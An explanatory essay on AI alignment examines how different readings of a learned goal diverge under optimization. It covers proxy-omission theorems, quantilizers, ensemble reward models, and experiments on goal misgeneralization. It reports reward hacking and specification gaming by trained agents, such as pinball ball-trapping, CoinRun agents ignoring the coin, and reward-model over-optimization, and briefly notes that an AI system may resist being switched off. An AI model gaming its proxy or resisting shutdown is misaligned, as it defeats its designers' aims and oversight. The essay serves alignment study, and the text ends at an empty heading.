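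Whether two candidates are antagonistic depends partly on what is possible. If the system could create happy lives that contained no suffering, it could satisfy the first candidate without making things worse by the standard of the second. But even if better technology made such lives possible, a system that maximized only happiness would not remove the last of the suffering if the same resources could produce more happy people.

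### What happens to a good that a candidate leaves out

The budget example used two goods and a particular formula. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about omissions. They assume the following:

- The world has *L* attributes that people care about, and true utility rises continuously with each of them.
- A cost function also rises continuously with each attribute, and only states whose cost is within a fixed limit are possible.
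- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- A robot has a proxy that rises continuously with some of the attributes but ignores at least one.
- The robot eventually pushes its proxy as high as the limit on costs allows.

They conclude that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible level. If an ignored attribute were still above that level, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have finished optimizing. The argument also works if we replace "true utility" with a second candidate extension, as long as that candidate values something the first one ignores.

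As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say, this outcome isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a government can buy five units of goods, and one candidate measures their value as *x* + 2*y* while another measures it as *y* alone. Both measures are highest when the government buys only *y*, so leaving out *x* does no harm.

Their second theorem concerns cases in which omissions do harm. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. Then, for any such level, the robot's final state will be no better than that level if an ignored attribute can fall low enough. Under some technical conditions, diminishing returns satisfy this assumption if the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as each attribute grows. Diminishing returns can therefore make omissions very harmful, even though they make different weights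 fairly harmless. When the first units of a good are the most valuable, a moderate difference in weights sacrifices only some of the less valuable units, but an omission sacrifices the most valuable ones too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 for each, for a total of 20. But revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The system would then raise both to about 7.1 and let the others fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. If it started with diversity and well-being at 6 each and the other two at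 3, the total would fall from 18 to 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

In this example the damage stops at 14.1, because the square of a negative attribute is positive, so pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The unlimited losses in the theorem require an attribute that can keep getting worse while the system keeps gaining from the decline. For a good such as art, the lowest level is probably having none. Freedom from pain is more worrying, because it could fall far below its present level.

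The philosopher Sven Neth criticizes the second theorem for similar reasons in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose the true value of a state is *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are amounts of two goods that cannot fall below zero. The proxy is *x*, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximizing *x* gives a true value of about 4.25, which is worse than starting with 3 of each good (worth 6) but better than starting with 2 of each (worth 4). The theorem's condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimizing the proxy would make things worse than they are now. The condition also excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although leaving a good out of the proxy can plainly do harm under those functions too.

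Neth suggests a simpler condition, **Actual Balance**, which holds when some feature that the proxy ignores is above its lowest level today, and every possible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than today. If the condition holds, a system that fully optimizes the proxy will eventually leave us worse off than if it had done nothing. It seems to hold for conscious experience, which the behavioural reading of "happiness" leaves out. Almost anyone who thinks experience matters would judge a world of cheerful machines that feel nothing to be worse than the present one. Neth also points out that a proxy with the wrong weights differs from one that leaves a feature out, and the theorem covers only omissions. The theorem therefore gives us no reason to reject a family of candidates that all value both liberty and freedom from pain.

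Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that a system can exchange any attribute for any other. In ordinary life, many of the things people value come together. An employer who cares only about output still has to keep the workers fed and rested, so a goal that omits their health may do it little harm. If the employer can replace the workers with machines, that protection disappears. Critics of the theorem argue that as systems become more capable, they can separate more of the goods that used to come together, but may also learn candidates that omit fewer of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof doesn't establish which process is faster.

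Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot leaves unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits, and the proxy measures the rest correctly, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Omitting a good does harm only when the system takes resources from it. Neth objects that people usually omit attributes because they can't measure them, so it is hard to see how anyone could check that the robot had left them unchanged.

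### Mistaking means for ends

A candidate can include everything that matters and still go badly wrong by valuing a means for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Both explanations fit her choice, but the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream only if the second is right.

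Their main example has three states, which we can call ordinary life, the means and the end. Ordinary life gives a reward of 0 per turn, the means gives −1, and the end gives a large reward *M*. On each turn of ordinary life, the agent can try to leave, and it succeeds with a small probability ε. From the means, it can stay or move on to the end. After one turn at the end, it returns to ordinary life.

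Let *M* be 1,000 and ε be 0.01. The best policy always moves on. With this policy, the agent waits 100 turns on average, spends one turn on the means and one at the end, and starts again, so it earns 999 points every 102 turns, or about 9.8 per turn. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, earning −1 per turn.

The means has a low reward but a high **value**, which is the reward an agent can expect from that state onward, compared with the long-run average. If ordinary life has a value of 0, the means has a value of about 979 and the end about 990. Marklund and colleagues study a proxy that blends reward and value. With 90% reward and 10% value, the proxy gives 0 for ordinary life, about 97 for the means and about 999 for the end. An agent that keeps moving on gets an average of about 10.7 proxy points per turn, while one that stays at the means gets 97. So the agent stays at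 the means, where its true reward is −1 per turn, the worst possible average. With these numbers, a blend with just over 1% value is enough to produce this result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of blending, however slight, if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof covers only this three-state example, but they suggest that other environments are at risk if the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an agent can stay indefinitely in some useful but unrewarding state.

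In the budget example, by contrast, moderate differences in the weights did little harm. One difference is that rewards here are linear in time. The thousandth turn at the means earns as much as the first, so the agent never has a reason to leave. The error is also small only in comparison with the prize. The proxy overvalues the means by 98 points per turn, while the best policy earns fewer than 10 points per turn. A guarantee that people lose at most twice the largest error doesn't help here, because they have only about 10 points per turn to lose.

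The mistake can easily arise in training. A common method learns rewards from people's choices between short sequences of events, and assumes that people consider only the rewards within each sequence. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues show that if each choice is between single steps from the same starting point, and people judge each step by the future it leads to, the method learns the value of every state instead of its reward, however many choices it is trained on. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to value each short success might keep producing short successes and never cure anyone, because a cured patient would stop coming. They also point to an agent trained on the video game *Montezuma's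 Revenge* that climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

Patients would presumably reject the therapist's goal if someone described it to them. Requiring that people endorse a candidate on reflection could therefore rule out many of these candidates, as long as people can see which state the system treats as an end. But some cases are disputable. People want knowledge, for example, partly because it is useful and partly for its own sake, and they may not know in what proportion.

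### Do returns diminish at very large scale?

Within one person's life, returns usually diminish. A second holiday in a month is less of a treat than the first. It is less obvious that returns diminish for the good of the world as a whole. Someone might think that saving a life matters just as much after a million others have been saved. That view is linear in lives, even if each of those people has diminishing returns to money.

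The essay *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* distinguishes views on which value can grow without limit from views on which it is bounded. The unbounded views it takes most seriously are roughly linear in resources. On these views, a future can achieve most of the possible value only if people use almost all the available resources, and use them well. On a bounded view, value levels off, so a modest share of the resources might be nearly as good as all of them. Resources could therefore be divided between a linear candidate and a bounded one with little loss by the standards of either. But a system that optimized only the linear candidate would have no reason to set anything aside for the bounded one.

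Candidates can also include the same goods but differ in how quickly returns diminish. Suppose one candidate scores a country at ln *x* + ln *y* and another at *x*/100 + ln *y*, and the government can buy 200 units in total. Under both candidates, the best choice is 100 units of each good, and near that point an extra unit of either good adds almost the same amount to both scores. If the budget is 100 times larger, the best choice is 10,000 units of each good under the first candidate, but 19,900 units of *x* and still only 100 of *y* under the second. By the first candidate's standard, choosing the second allocation is as bad as losing 86% of the larger budget.

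Neither candidate has left anything out, and evidence from the smaller budget would hardly distinguish them. So even when the acceptable candidates value the same goods and returns diminish on the candidate people have in mind, returns on the candidate the system learned must also diminish at a similar rate. Still, the country has as much *y* as before and far more *x*, so it has improved even by the first candidate's standard. That will satisfy a person who asks whether the country is better than before, but not one who asks whether it is close to the best possible.

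*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, takes the more demanding view. It proposes that the value of the future is the product of many factors, so a future can do well on most of them and still be far from the best. If ten factors each reach 90% of their best level, the product is only 35% of the maximum. If nine are perfect and the tenth is zero, the product is zero, although the average is still 90%. This model is related to the logarithmic budget, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. On a product scale, Ms. Green's division of the budget gives Mr. Red 71% of his best result, but ten independent differences of that size would leave him with about 3%.

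Candidates can value the same thing and still rank futures very differently. Population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be and how well off, provides an example. On the total view, the best future is the one with the most total welfare. On a critical-level view, each life adds its welfare minus a fixed critical level. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* explains that the best future on the total view might contain vast numbers of people with comparatively low welfare, and a small population with excellent lives would miss almost all of the possible value. On the critical-level view, the opposite could be true. Suppose one future has a trillion lives at a welfare of 1 and another has 100 million lives at a welfare of 100. On the total view, the smaller population scores 1% as much as the larger one. With a critical level of 5, the smaller population scores 9.5 billion and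 the larger one scores minus 4 trillion.

A future that achieves 1% of the possible value need not be bleak. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor warns that such fractions can suggest a hollow or barren world, when our own world with all the harm removed might also be a tiny fraction of the best possible. Supporters of the total view could therefore find the smaller population in this example acceptable, though far from ideal. Supporters of the critical-level view could not find the larger population acceptable, since they would prefer an empty world.

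## Acting on several candidates at once, and searching less hard

A system that has several candidate extensions of a concept can keep them all instead of picking one as its goal. It can then combine their scores, and different ways of combining them lead to different choices.

In an invented case, a government doesn't know whether "happiness" means positive emotion or satisfaction with life, and it can afford only one of three programmes. Festivals score 11 for emotion and 2 for satisfaction, job training scores 2 and 9, and parks score 6 and 6. The table compares five rules. The rule of fixing one candidate has two rows, one for each candidate.

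| Rule | Festivals (11, 2) | Training (2, 9) | Parks (6, 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one candidate: emotion | 11 | 2 | 6 | Festivals |
| Fix one candidate: satisfaction | 2 | 9 | 6 | Training |
| Maximize the average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | Festivals |
| Maximize the minimum | 2 | 2 | 6 | Parks |
| Maximize the sum of logarithms | 3.09 | 2.89 | 3.58 | Parks |
| Use whichever candidate scores highest | 11 | 9 | 6 | Festivals |

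If 5 is good enough on each scale, only parks are good enough on both, though neither candidate ranks them first. If emotion is the right reading with probability *p*, festivals average 2 + 9*p*, training averages 9 − 7*p*, and parks always average 6, so parks have the highest average only if *p* is between about 43% and 44%. If the system instead averages the logarithms of the scores, using the same probabilities as weights, parks come first when *p* is between about 27% and 64%.

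If any available option reaches the threshold on every candidate, the option with the highest minimum does too. This doesn't require cross-acceptability. Optimizing either candidate alone gives a 2 on the other, yet maximizing the minimum selects a programme that is good enough for both. A pessimist about single candidates could therefore be fairly optimistic about a set of them, as long as a jointly acceptable option exists and the set leaves out nothing important. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms doesn't guarantee a jointly acceptable result, because it ranks an option at (30, 1) above one at (5, 5), since 30 × 1 is more than 5 × 5.

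Using the minimum has the drawback of ignoring every score except the worst, so it selects (6, 6) over (5.9, 1,000). In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that anyone who uses such a rule needs a good reason to think it will work, and could build that reason into a weighted average instead. If the reason is that any score below 5 would be a disaster, we can subtract 100 points from every such score. Festivals then average −43.5, training −44.5 and parks 6. The average now selects parks, as the minimum does, but it would still select (5.9, 1,000) over (6, 6).

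Armstrong's argument works well when the reason concerns what people value. It works less well when the reason is that nobody trusts the probabilities, because a weighted average requires probabilities and taking the minimum doesn't. The sum of logarithms is compatible with his view, since it averages the scores after applying diminishing returns to them.

### Switching from case to case

If a system applies the highest-score rule once, to whole futures, it always chooses a future that some candidate ranks first. It therefore never chooses a compromise, and the candidate whose score is easiest to raise determines the choice. The results can be worse if the system applies the rule to each decision separately.

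Suppose the government has to make two decisions. In spring it chooses between a carnival at (10, 0) and a sports league at (9, 8), and in autumn between an exam course at (0, 10) and a choir at (8, 9). The highest score in spring is the carnival's 10 for emotion, and the highest in autumn is the exam course's 10 for satisfaction. Together they give 10 points on each scale, whereas the league and the choir would have given 17.

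Ms. Green would have chosen the carnival and the choir, for 18 points of emotion, and Mr. Red would have chosen the league and the exam course, for 18 points of satisfaction. Choosing the carnival followed one respectable reading of "happiness" and choosing the exam course followed the other, but neither reading supports choosing both.

Cross-acceptability doesn't prevent this, because it concerns only the results of pursuing a single candidate throughout. People who prefer to drive on the left can accept a country where everyone drives on the right, and vice versa, but nobody would accept drivers choosing a side at each junction. So a mixture of acceptable extensions may not be acceptable itself. Using "temperature" in one sense in a physics lesson and another at the beach does no harm, because nobody has to combine the results.

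### Happy people and videos of happy people

Armstrong suggests the logarithmic mix for the AI system that has learned its goal from videos of happy people. Let *R*₁ be a reward for making people happy and *R*₂ a reward for making videos of happy people. If the system maximizes log(*R*₁) + log(*R*₂), he expects it to make a lot of videos but also a lot of happy people.

Suppose that *R*₁ counts happy people, *R*₂ counts videos, and a video costs a thousandth as much as making someone happy. A system that added the two counts would spend everything on videos. If it added their logarithms instead, a 1% increase in either count would add the same amount to the total, so the system would spend half its budget on each, whatever they cost. It would waste the half spent on videos, but the other half would still make people happy. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that even a goal of making paperclips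 is easy to combine with human flourishing, because a system can produce more of both.

In the same interview, Armstrong calls conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method" and says he isn't claiming that it always works. It can't work if the set contains no acceptable candidate. For example, a mix of "make many videos" and "make long videos" would produce many long videos and perhaps no happy people. He therefore thinks that getting the right candidate into the set is a bigger challenge than choosing among the candidates. Most machine-learning methods, he says, generate only one candidate. Ensembles, which train several models on the same task, generate a few more, and Bayesian methods generate a huge number but need someone to supply prior probabilities for them.

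Neth compares the things people value to parties bargaining over fixed resources. A good settlement leaves some resources for parties that the proxy doesn't represent, but a system that optimizes the proxy serves only the parties it represents. Several proxies together represent more parties than one does. But if nobody can measure some feature that matters, every proxy may leave it out.

The set also must not contain too many near-duplicates. If it contains ten slightly different versions of the video candidate and one candidate for happy people, and each counts equally, only about an eleventh of the budget goes to people. Duplicates don't affect the minimum score, but a single absurd candidate can rule out an option by giving it a very low score.

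The mix also needs a sensible zero point. Suppose someone adds the same number *s* to every score in the example of the three programmes. The sum of logarithms is highest when the product of the scores is highest, and the product is now (11 + *s*)(2 + *s*) for festivals and (6 + *s*)² for parks. These are equal at *s* = 14. Above that, the mix selects festivals, because a logarithm is nearly a straight line when all the scores are far from zero, so the mix behaves like an average. Changing the units, by contrast, does not affect which programme the mix selects. If someone recorded satisfaction in tenths of a point, the mix would still select parks, whereas the average would switch to training and the minimum to festivals.

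A natural zero comes from bargaining theory. John Nash's solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would have without an agreement, so a system could measure each candidate's gain over the result of doing nothing. If doing nothing scores 3 on both scales, festivals and training each make things worse by one candidate's measure. The logarithm of a negative gain is undefined, so the system has to rule both out, leaving parks. But it would also have to reject a programme that lowered satisfaction by a hundredth of a point and raised emotion by a thousand points. The rule is also harder to justify if the present is terrible by one candidate's measure, because it treats the present as an acceptable fallback.

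As Armstrong says, the mix doesn't really work for antagonistic candidates. If every gain for one candidate is a loss for the other, no action scores better than inaction on both measures, so when inaction is set as the zero point, the system does nothing.

### Choosing at random from the best options

Another approach is to keep a single candidate but search less hard for its highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a **quantilizer**, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarized. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by the system's utility function and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. At *q* = 1 it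 samples from the whole base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

The safety argument is short. Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction *q* of the distribution and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. This multiplies them by 1/*q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

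*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*).

A *q*-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. This bound holds for every measure of harm, so the designer doesn't have to know which one is right.

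We can treat disagreement between candidates as such a cost. Suppose the system uses *u*₁ and we want to know how well it will do by *u*₂. Let *c*(*a*) be the amount by which *u*₁'s score for action *a* exceeds *u*₂'s, or zero if it doesn't. If *c* averages δ over the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected score on *u*₂ is at least its expected score on *u*₁ minus δ/*q*. Agreement in ordinary cases therefore limits how much worse a quantilizer can do by *u*₂ than by *u*₁, though it is weak evidence about what a maximizer will do.

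In the earlier example of a million countries, Ms. Green's search for the most emotion always ended at one of the hundred strange countries, which are terrible for satisfaction. The table shows the average results, in standard deviations from the mean, if she instead picks at random from the top fraction.

| Ms. Green picks from | Chance of a strange country | Average emotion | Average satisfaction |
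|---|---|---|---|
| All the countries | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 10.0 | −10.0 |

Mr. Red does best out of these options when she picks from the top 1%. She misses countries they would both like if she searches less hard, and finds too many of the strange ones if she searches harder. But to know where to stop, she would need some idea of how many strange countries there are.

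### How other restraints compare

Developers of language models often restrain them differently, by penalizing departures from the base model while maximizing expected reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes such methods. The penalty limits how far behaviour changes overall, but it can still allow a very rare action to become thousands of times more likely. Kwa and colleagues' result about heavy-tailed errors depends on this possibility. A quantilizer instead caps how much more likely each action can become. If people would make some disastrous mistake once in a billion decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer would make it at most once in a hundred million.

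*When to use quantilization* raises a similar objection to agents that choose whichever action has the best combination of reward and resemblance to human behaviour. These agents tend to choose a single action, which may contain any amount of "counterfeit utility". A quantilizer spreads its choices over many actions, so if an adversary hid all the harm in one of them, the quantilizer usually wouldn't choose it.

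*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about weaker search by a different argument. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing that much improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the proxy people have written is one of those that would help.

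One can also stop a search partway. In what Neth calls "chill optimization", people optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and then try to construct a better proxy. He points out that they may notice too late, because harm can be delayed, and that an AI system may not let them switch it off. Having several candidates would make it a little easier to notice in time. A system that maximizes *u*₁ can also calculate *u*₂ and stop when *u*₂ starts to fall, without anyone having to know the true value. It would still miss any harm that none of the candidates measures.

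### What a weaker search gives up

The cap on each action's probability applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If a person would find a plan that cures some disease once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose that plan at most once in ten thousand attempts. So a quantilizer suits tasks that people already do fairly well and want done somewhat better, and is much less useful for tasks that nobody has managed.

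The bound also gives little protection if ordinary behaviour is already harmful. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 1,000 points of good by the other candidate's measure and half do 1,000 points of harm, so the average is zero. A 0.5-quantilizer could select exactly the harmful half. The bound still holds, because the average harm only doubles, from 500 to 1,000, but the benefits that offset it are gone. MIRI lists this as a known weakness, along with poor behaviour in repeated games. A 0.5-quantilizer that makes twenty separate choices can make a particular sequence 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole sequence restores the bound, but requires specifying a base distribution over entire plans.

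*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the problem of harmful ordinary behaviour with a small numerical model in which the average true reward starts at 0.31. When a proxy overrates bad outputs that are initially rare, unrestricted optimization raises the true reward to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40, while a method with a limited range of adjustments ends at 0.60. When another proxy overrates an output that is easy to reach from the starting behaviour, the limited method lowers the true reward to 0.04 at one setting, while the proxy score is 0.87. Limiting a search helps only if the cases on which the candidates badly disagree are hard to reach.

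The guarantee also depends on what the designer left out of the goal. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the reward the system observes and a hidden part it doesn't. If the hidden part has an upper limit, quantilization gives the best guaranteed performance. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or maximization gives a better guarantee. If it has neither, only imitation has any guarantee.

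Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people doing each task as the base distribution. In one, the system had to play pinball without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could score points forever. In another, a one-legged robot got reward for leaning forwards, although the real aim was to travel far without falling. The third rewarded a car for how far right it was, and a maximizer kept it on the right-hand hill instead of driving it to the finish.

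On all three tasks, the quantilizers earned a higher true reward than a maximizer, which did well on the stated reward but badly on the true one. The quantilizer that picked from the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation on the robot task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car task and on the pinball task, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. Most of the benefit on these tasks apparently came from staying close to what people did rather than from selecting among their actions.

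### Asking people

When candidates disagree, the system could ask someone which one to use. In the example of the three programmes, suppose each reading of "happiness" is equally likely to be right. A government that finds out first will choose festivals or training accordingly and score 11 or 9, for an average of 10. Without asking, it can expect at most 6.5. Finding out therefore raises the expected score by 3.5 points, if there is a fact about which reading is right. If there is no such fact, the average of 10 only measures success by whichever reading the person who answers chooses.

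A system does not need to ask for clarification every time its candidates differ. If some option is good enough by all of them, the system can take that option without choosing between the candidates. If there is no such option, combining the scores only determines which candidate's standard goes unmet, so asking is more valuable.

With present systems, it is often easy to ask people which extension they want. Armstrong describes an AI system trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays that had instead learned to detect chest drains, which doctors use to treat collapsed lungs. If it had produced both classifiers, its programmers could easily have chosen the one they wanted. But Armstrong regards asking as a stopgap. He says in the AXRP interview that relying on human feedback to choose between extensions won't work in the end. He would rather extend the feedback towards some idealized version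 of what people would say. But that idealized version is also an extrapolation, and people could idealize the feedback in more than one way.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, is cautiously optimistic that systems can generate several candidates and detect when they conflict. He is much less sure what should happen next in a very advanced system. The conflict might be between two abstract concepts in the system's model of the world, each too complicated for a person to understand. An image classifier can show someone a few pictures, but Byrnes doesn't know how to write code that turns this kind of conflict into a question.

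A system motivated to learn what people want in ambiguous situations might work out for itself how to ask them. But Byrnes points out that asking could then no longer safeguard against problems with that motivation. "What people want" is also a learned concept with several candidate extensions, and a system that had learned a bad one would use it to decide when to ask, how to describe the options, and how to interpret the answer.

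## What experiments with trained systems show

The examples so far are imaginary. Experiments with trained systems can show whether candidate extensions that agree during training diverge afterwards, and how well a system that optimizes one of them performs by the standards of the others. However, most of these experiments include a candidate that nobody would accept, so they address only part of the dispute.

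### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents were still good at dodging obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents had apparently learned something closer to "go right".

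Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. The researchers could use this remedy because they knew which candidate was right. In another game, where a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, a little variation wasn't enough. The agents kept heading for the top right corner even when the cheese was only somewhere near it during training, and they stopped relying on the corner only when the region that could contain the cheese became quite large.

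A third game comes closer to a conflict between two reasonable readings. Researchers trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put them in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem 89% of the time, so they generalized by colour rather than shape. Nothing in the training favoured either reading, and a designer could easily have considered both reasonable. But if the goal was to reach lines, an agent that goes to the gem has failed completely. Two readings can therefore be equally reasonable without being cross-acceptable.

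*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent, ACE, designed to recover both candidates in the coin game. ACE explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and compared what it saw with its training. It produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version of the agent then maximized the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at one picture illustrating each hypothesis and chose the coin. The table shows how often each agent got the coin when the coin could be anywhere.

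| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than the simple program, which got the coin only when it happened to run into it. The averaging agent did better than both without help from a person, which is modest evidence for keeping several candidates. The two goals are easy to combine, since an agent can usually get the coin and then go right. But Armstrong and colleagues scored the agents only on coins, so we don't know how much worse the agent that pursued the coin did at going right. ACE also practised in the new levels for 100,000 steps, which may explain some of its advantage, although this was a small amount of practice compared with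 the 200 million steps of original training.

The coin experiments show that candidate extensions can diverge after training and that a system may learn the wrong one. They don't test the benign view, which holds that the choice between extensions doesn't matter if all of them are acceptable. "Go right" is acceptable only in the weakest sense, that it fits the training levels. Nobody wanted an agent that goes right, and supporters of the benign view never claimed that such an agent was acceptable.

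### Whether a system can find the candidates

A system needs more than one candidate before it can combine them or ask people about them. Lee and colleagues train a single neural network with several outputs, called heads, that must each fit the labelled pictures. The network also sees unlabelled pictures in which the features vary more freely, and the training penalizes any two heads whose answers on these pictures are statistically dependent. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because one head could reverse another's answers while relying on the same feature. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right.

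One of their tests used pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst. Their method reached 82.4% with two heads, while an ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks reached 34.8%. Using labels to choose the better of the two networks raised the ensemble's accuracy only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to classify by background. This supports Armstrong's view that getting a good candidate into the set is harder than choosing among the candidates.

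With only four labels from the new pictures, the method beat two other methods that used 128. On a standard set of celebrity photographs, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. Another method reached 81.1% there, but it had extra labels for tuning.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, has released a benchmark based on the faces with "happy" or "sad" written on them. It is meant to measure how well an image classifier avoids learning the wrong feature. This ability is useful, but both the benchmark and the bird test supply pictures in which the features conflict. For a system that changes the world, the important cases may be ones it has yet to create, so there would be no unlabelled pictures of them to supply.

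### How often a proxy first helps and then harms

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing the wrong reward eventually makes the outcome worse. They generated many small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and branching trees of choices. For each world they drew two random reward functions and treated one as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from very close to the true reward to largely unrelated to it. They then optimized each proxy under increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

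Their explanation is geometric. If the possible policies are points in a room, optimization moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a wall. It then moves along the wall, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. To illustrate with numbers that are not theirs, suppose a policy has two features, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 10. The proxy is *x* + *y* and the true reward is *y* − *x*/2. A policy that starts at (2, 5) has a true reward of 4. Optimization raises both features equally until the policy reaches (7, 10), where the true reward is 6.5. From there only *x* can rise, so the policy ends at (10, 10), where the true reward is 5.

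Karwowski and colleagues would count this as a case of Goodhart's law, although the policy ends up better than it began. The 19.3% therefore doesn't measure how often training ends in disaster, and the remaining experiments aren't necessarily all successes, since a true reward that never falls may still level off far below what anyone would accept.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any two reward functions conflict somewhere, yet in about four fifths of these experiments, optimizing one never lowered the other after first raising it. Such a fall was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward, and more likely under greater optimization pressure. But random reward functions on a small grid are a poor model of two readings of "happiness", so the 19.3% figure shouldn't be applied to human concepts.

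### Five models of the same preferences

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If several reward models are trained on the same choices, each is a candidate extension of whatever those choices expressed.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied a set of five reward models trained on the same data, using a method from earlier work by Gao and colleagues. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for people, and its scores were treated as the truth. The five much smaller models were trained on its choices between pairs of answers, and differed only in their random starting points and the order in which they saw the data. In some experiments the researchers reversed a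 quarter of the choices, because human annotators disagree about a quarter of the time.

The researchers optimized in two ways. One was **best-of-*n* sampling**, in which a language model writes *n* answers to a question, here up to 12,500, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other was training the language model itself by reinforcement learning. In each case the objective was a single reward model's score, the average of the five scores, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for their variance.

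With best-of-*n*, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to **over-optimization**, where the true score begins to fall as *n* grows. The average led to it when the training choices contained errors. All three ways of combining the scores still beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% without the errors and 75% with them.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Using the lowest score or penalizing variance reduced over-optimization, but prevented it completely only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original language model. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, and the language model then performed considerably worse.

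Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning. When the objective was their average score, the variance among them almost tripled if the training choices were free of errors, and grew about two and a half times if they weren't. This is direct evidence for the pessimist's claim that optimization moves towards cases where candidates disagree, even when the objective includes all of them. Adding a variance penalty, a fairly simple change to the objective, prevented most of this drift. With the penalty and the same erroneous choices, the variance grew by only about 20%.

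In these experiments, the large reward model defined the right answer, so the uncertainty was about what that answer was. The results show that a set of imperfect guesses can be safer to optimize for than a single guess. Their implications are less clear when several candidates are equally right.

### Reward models that score one another's choices

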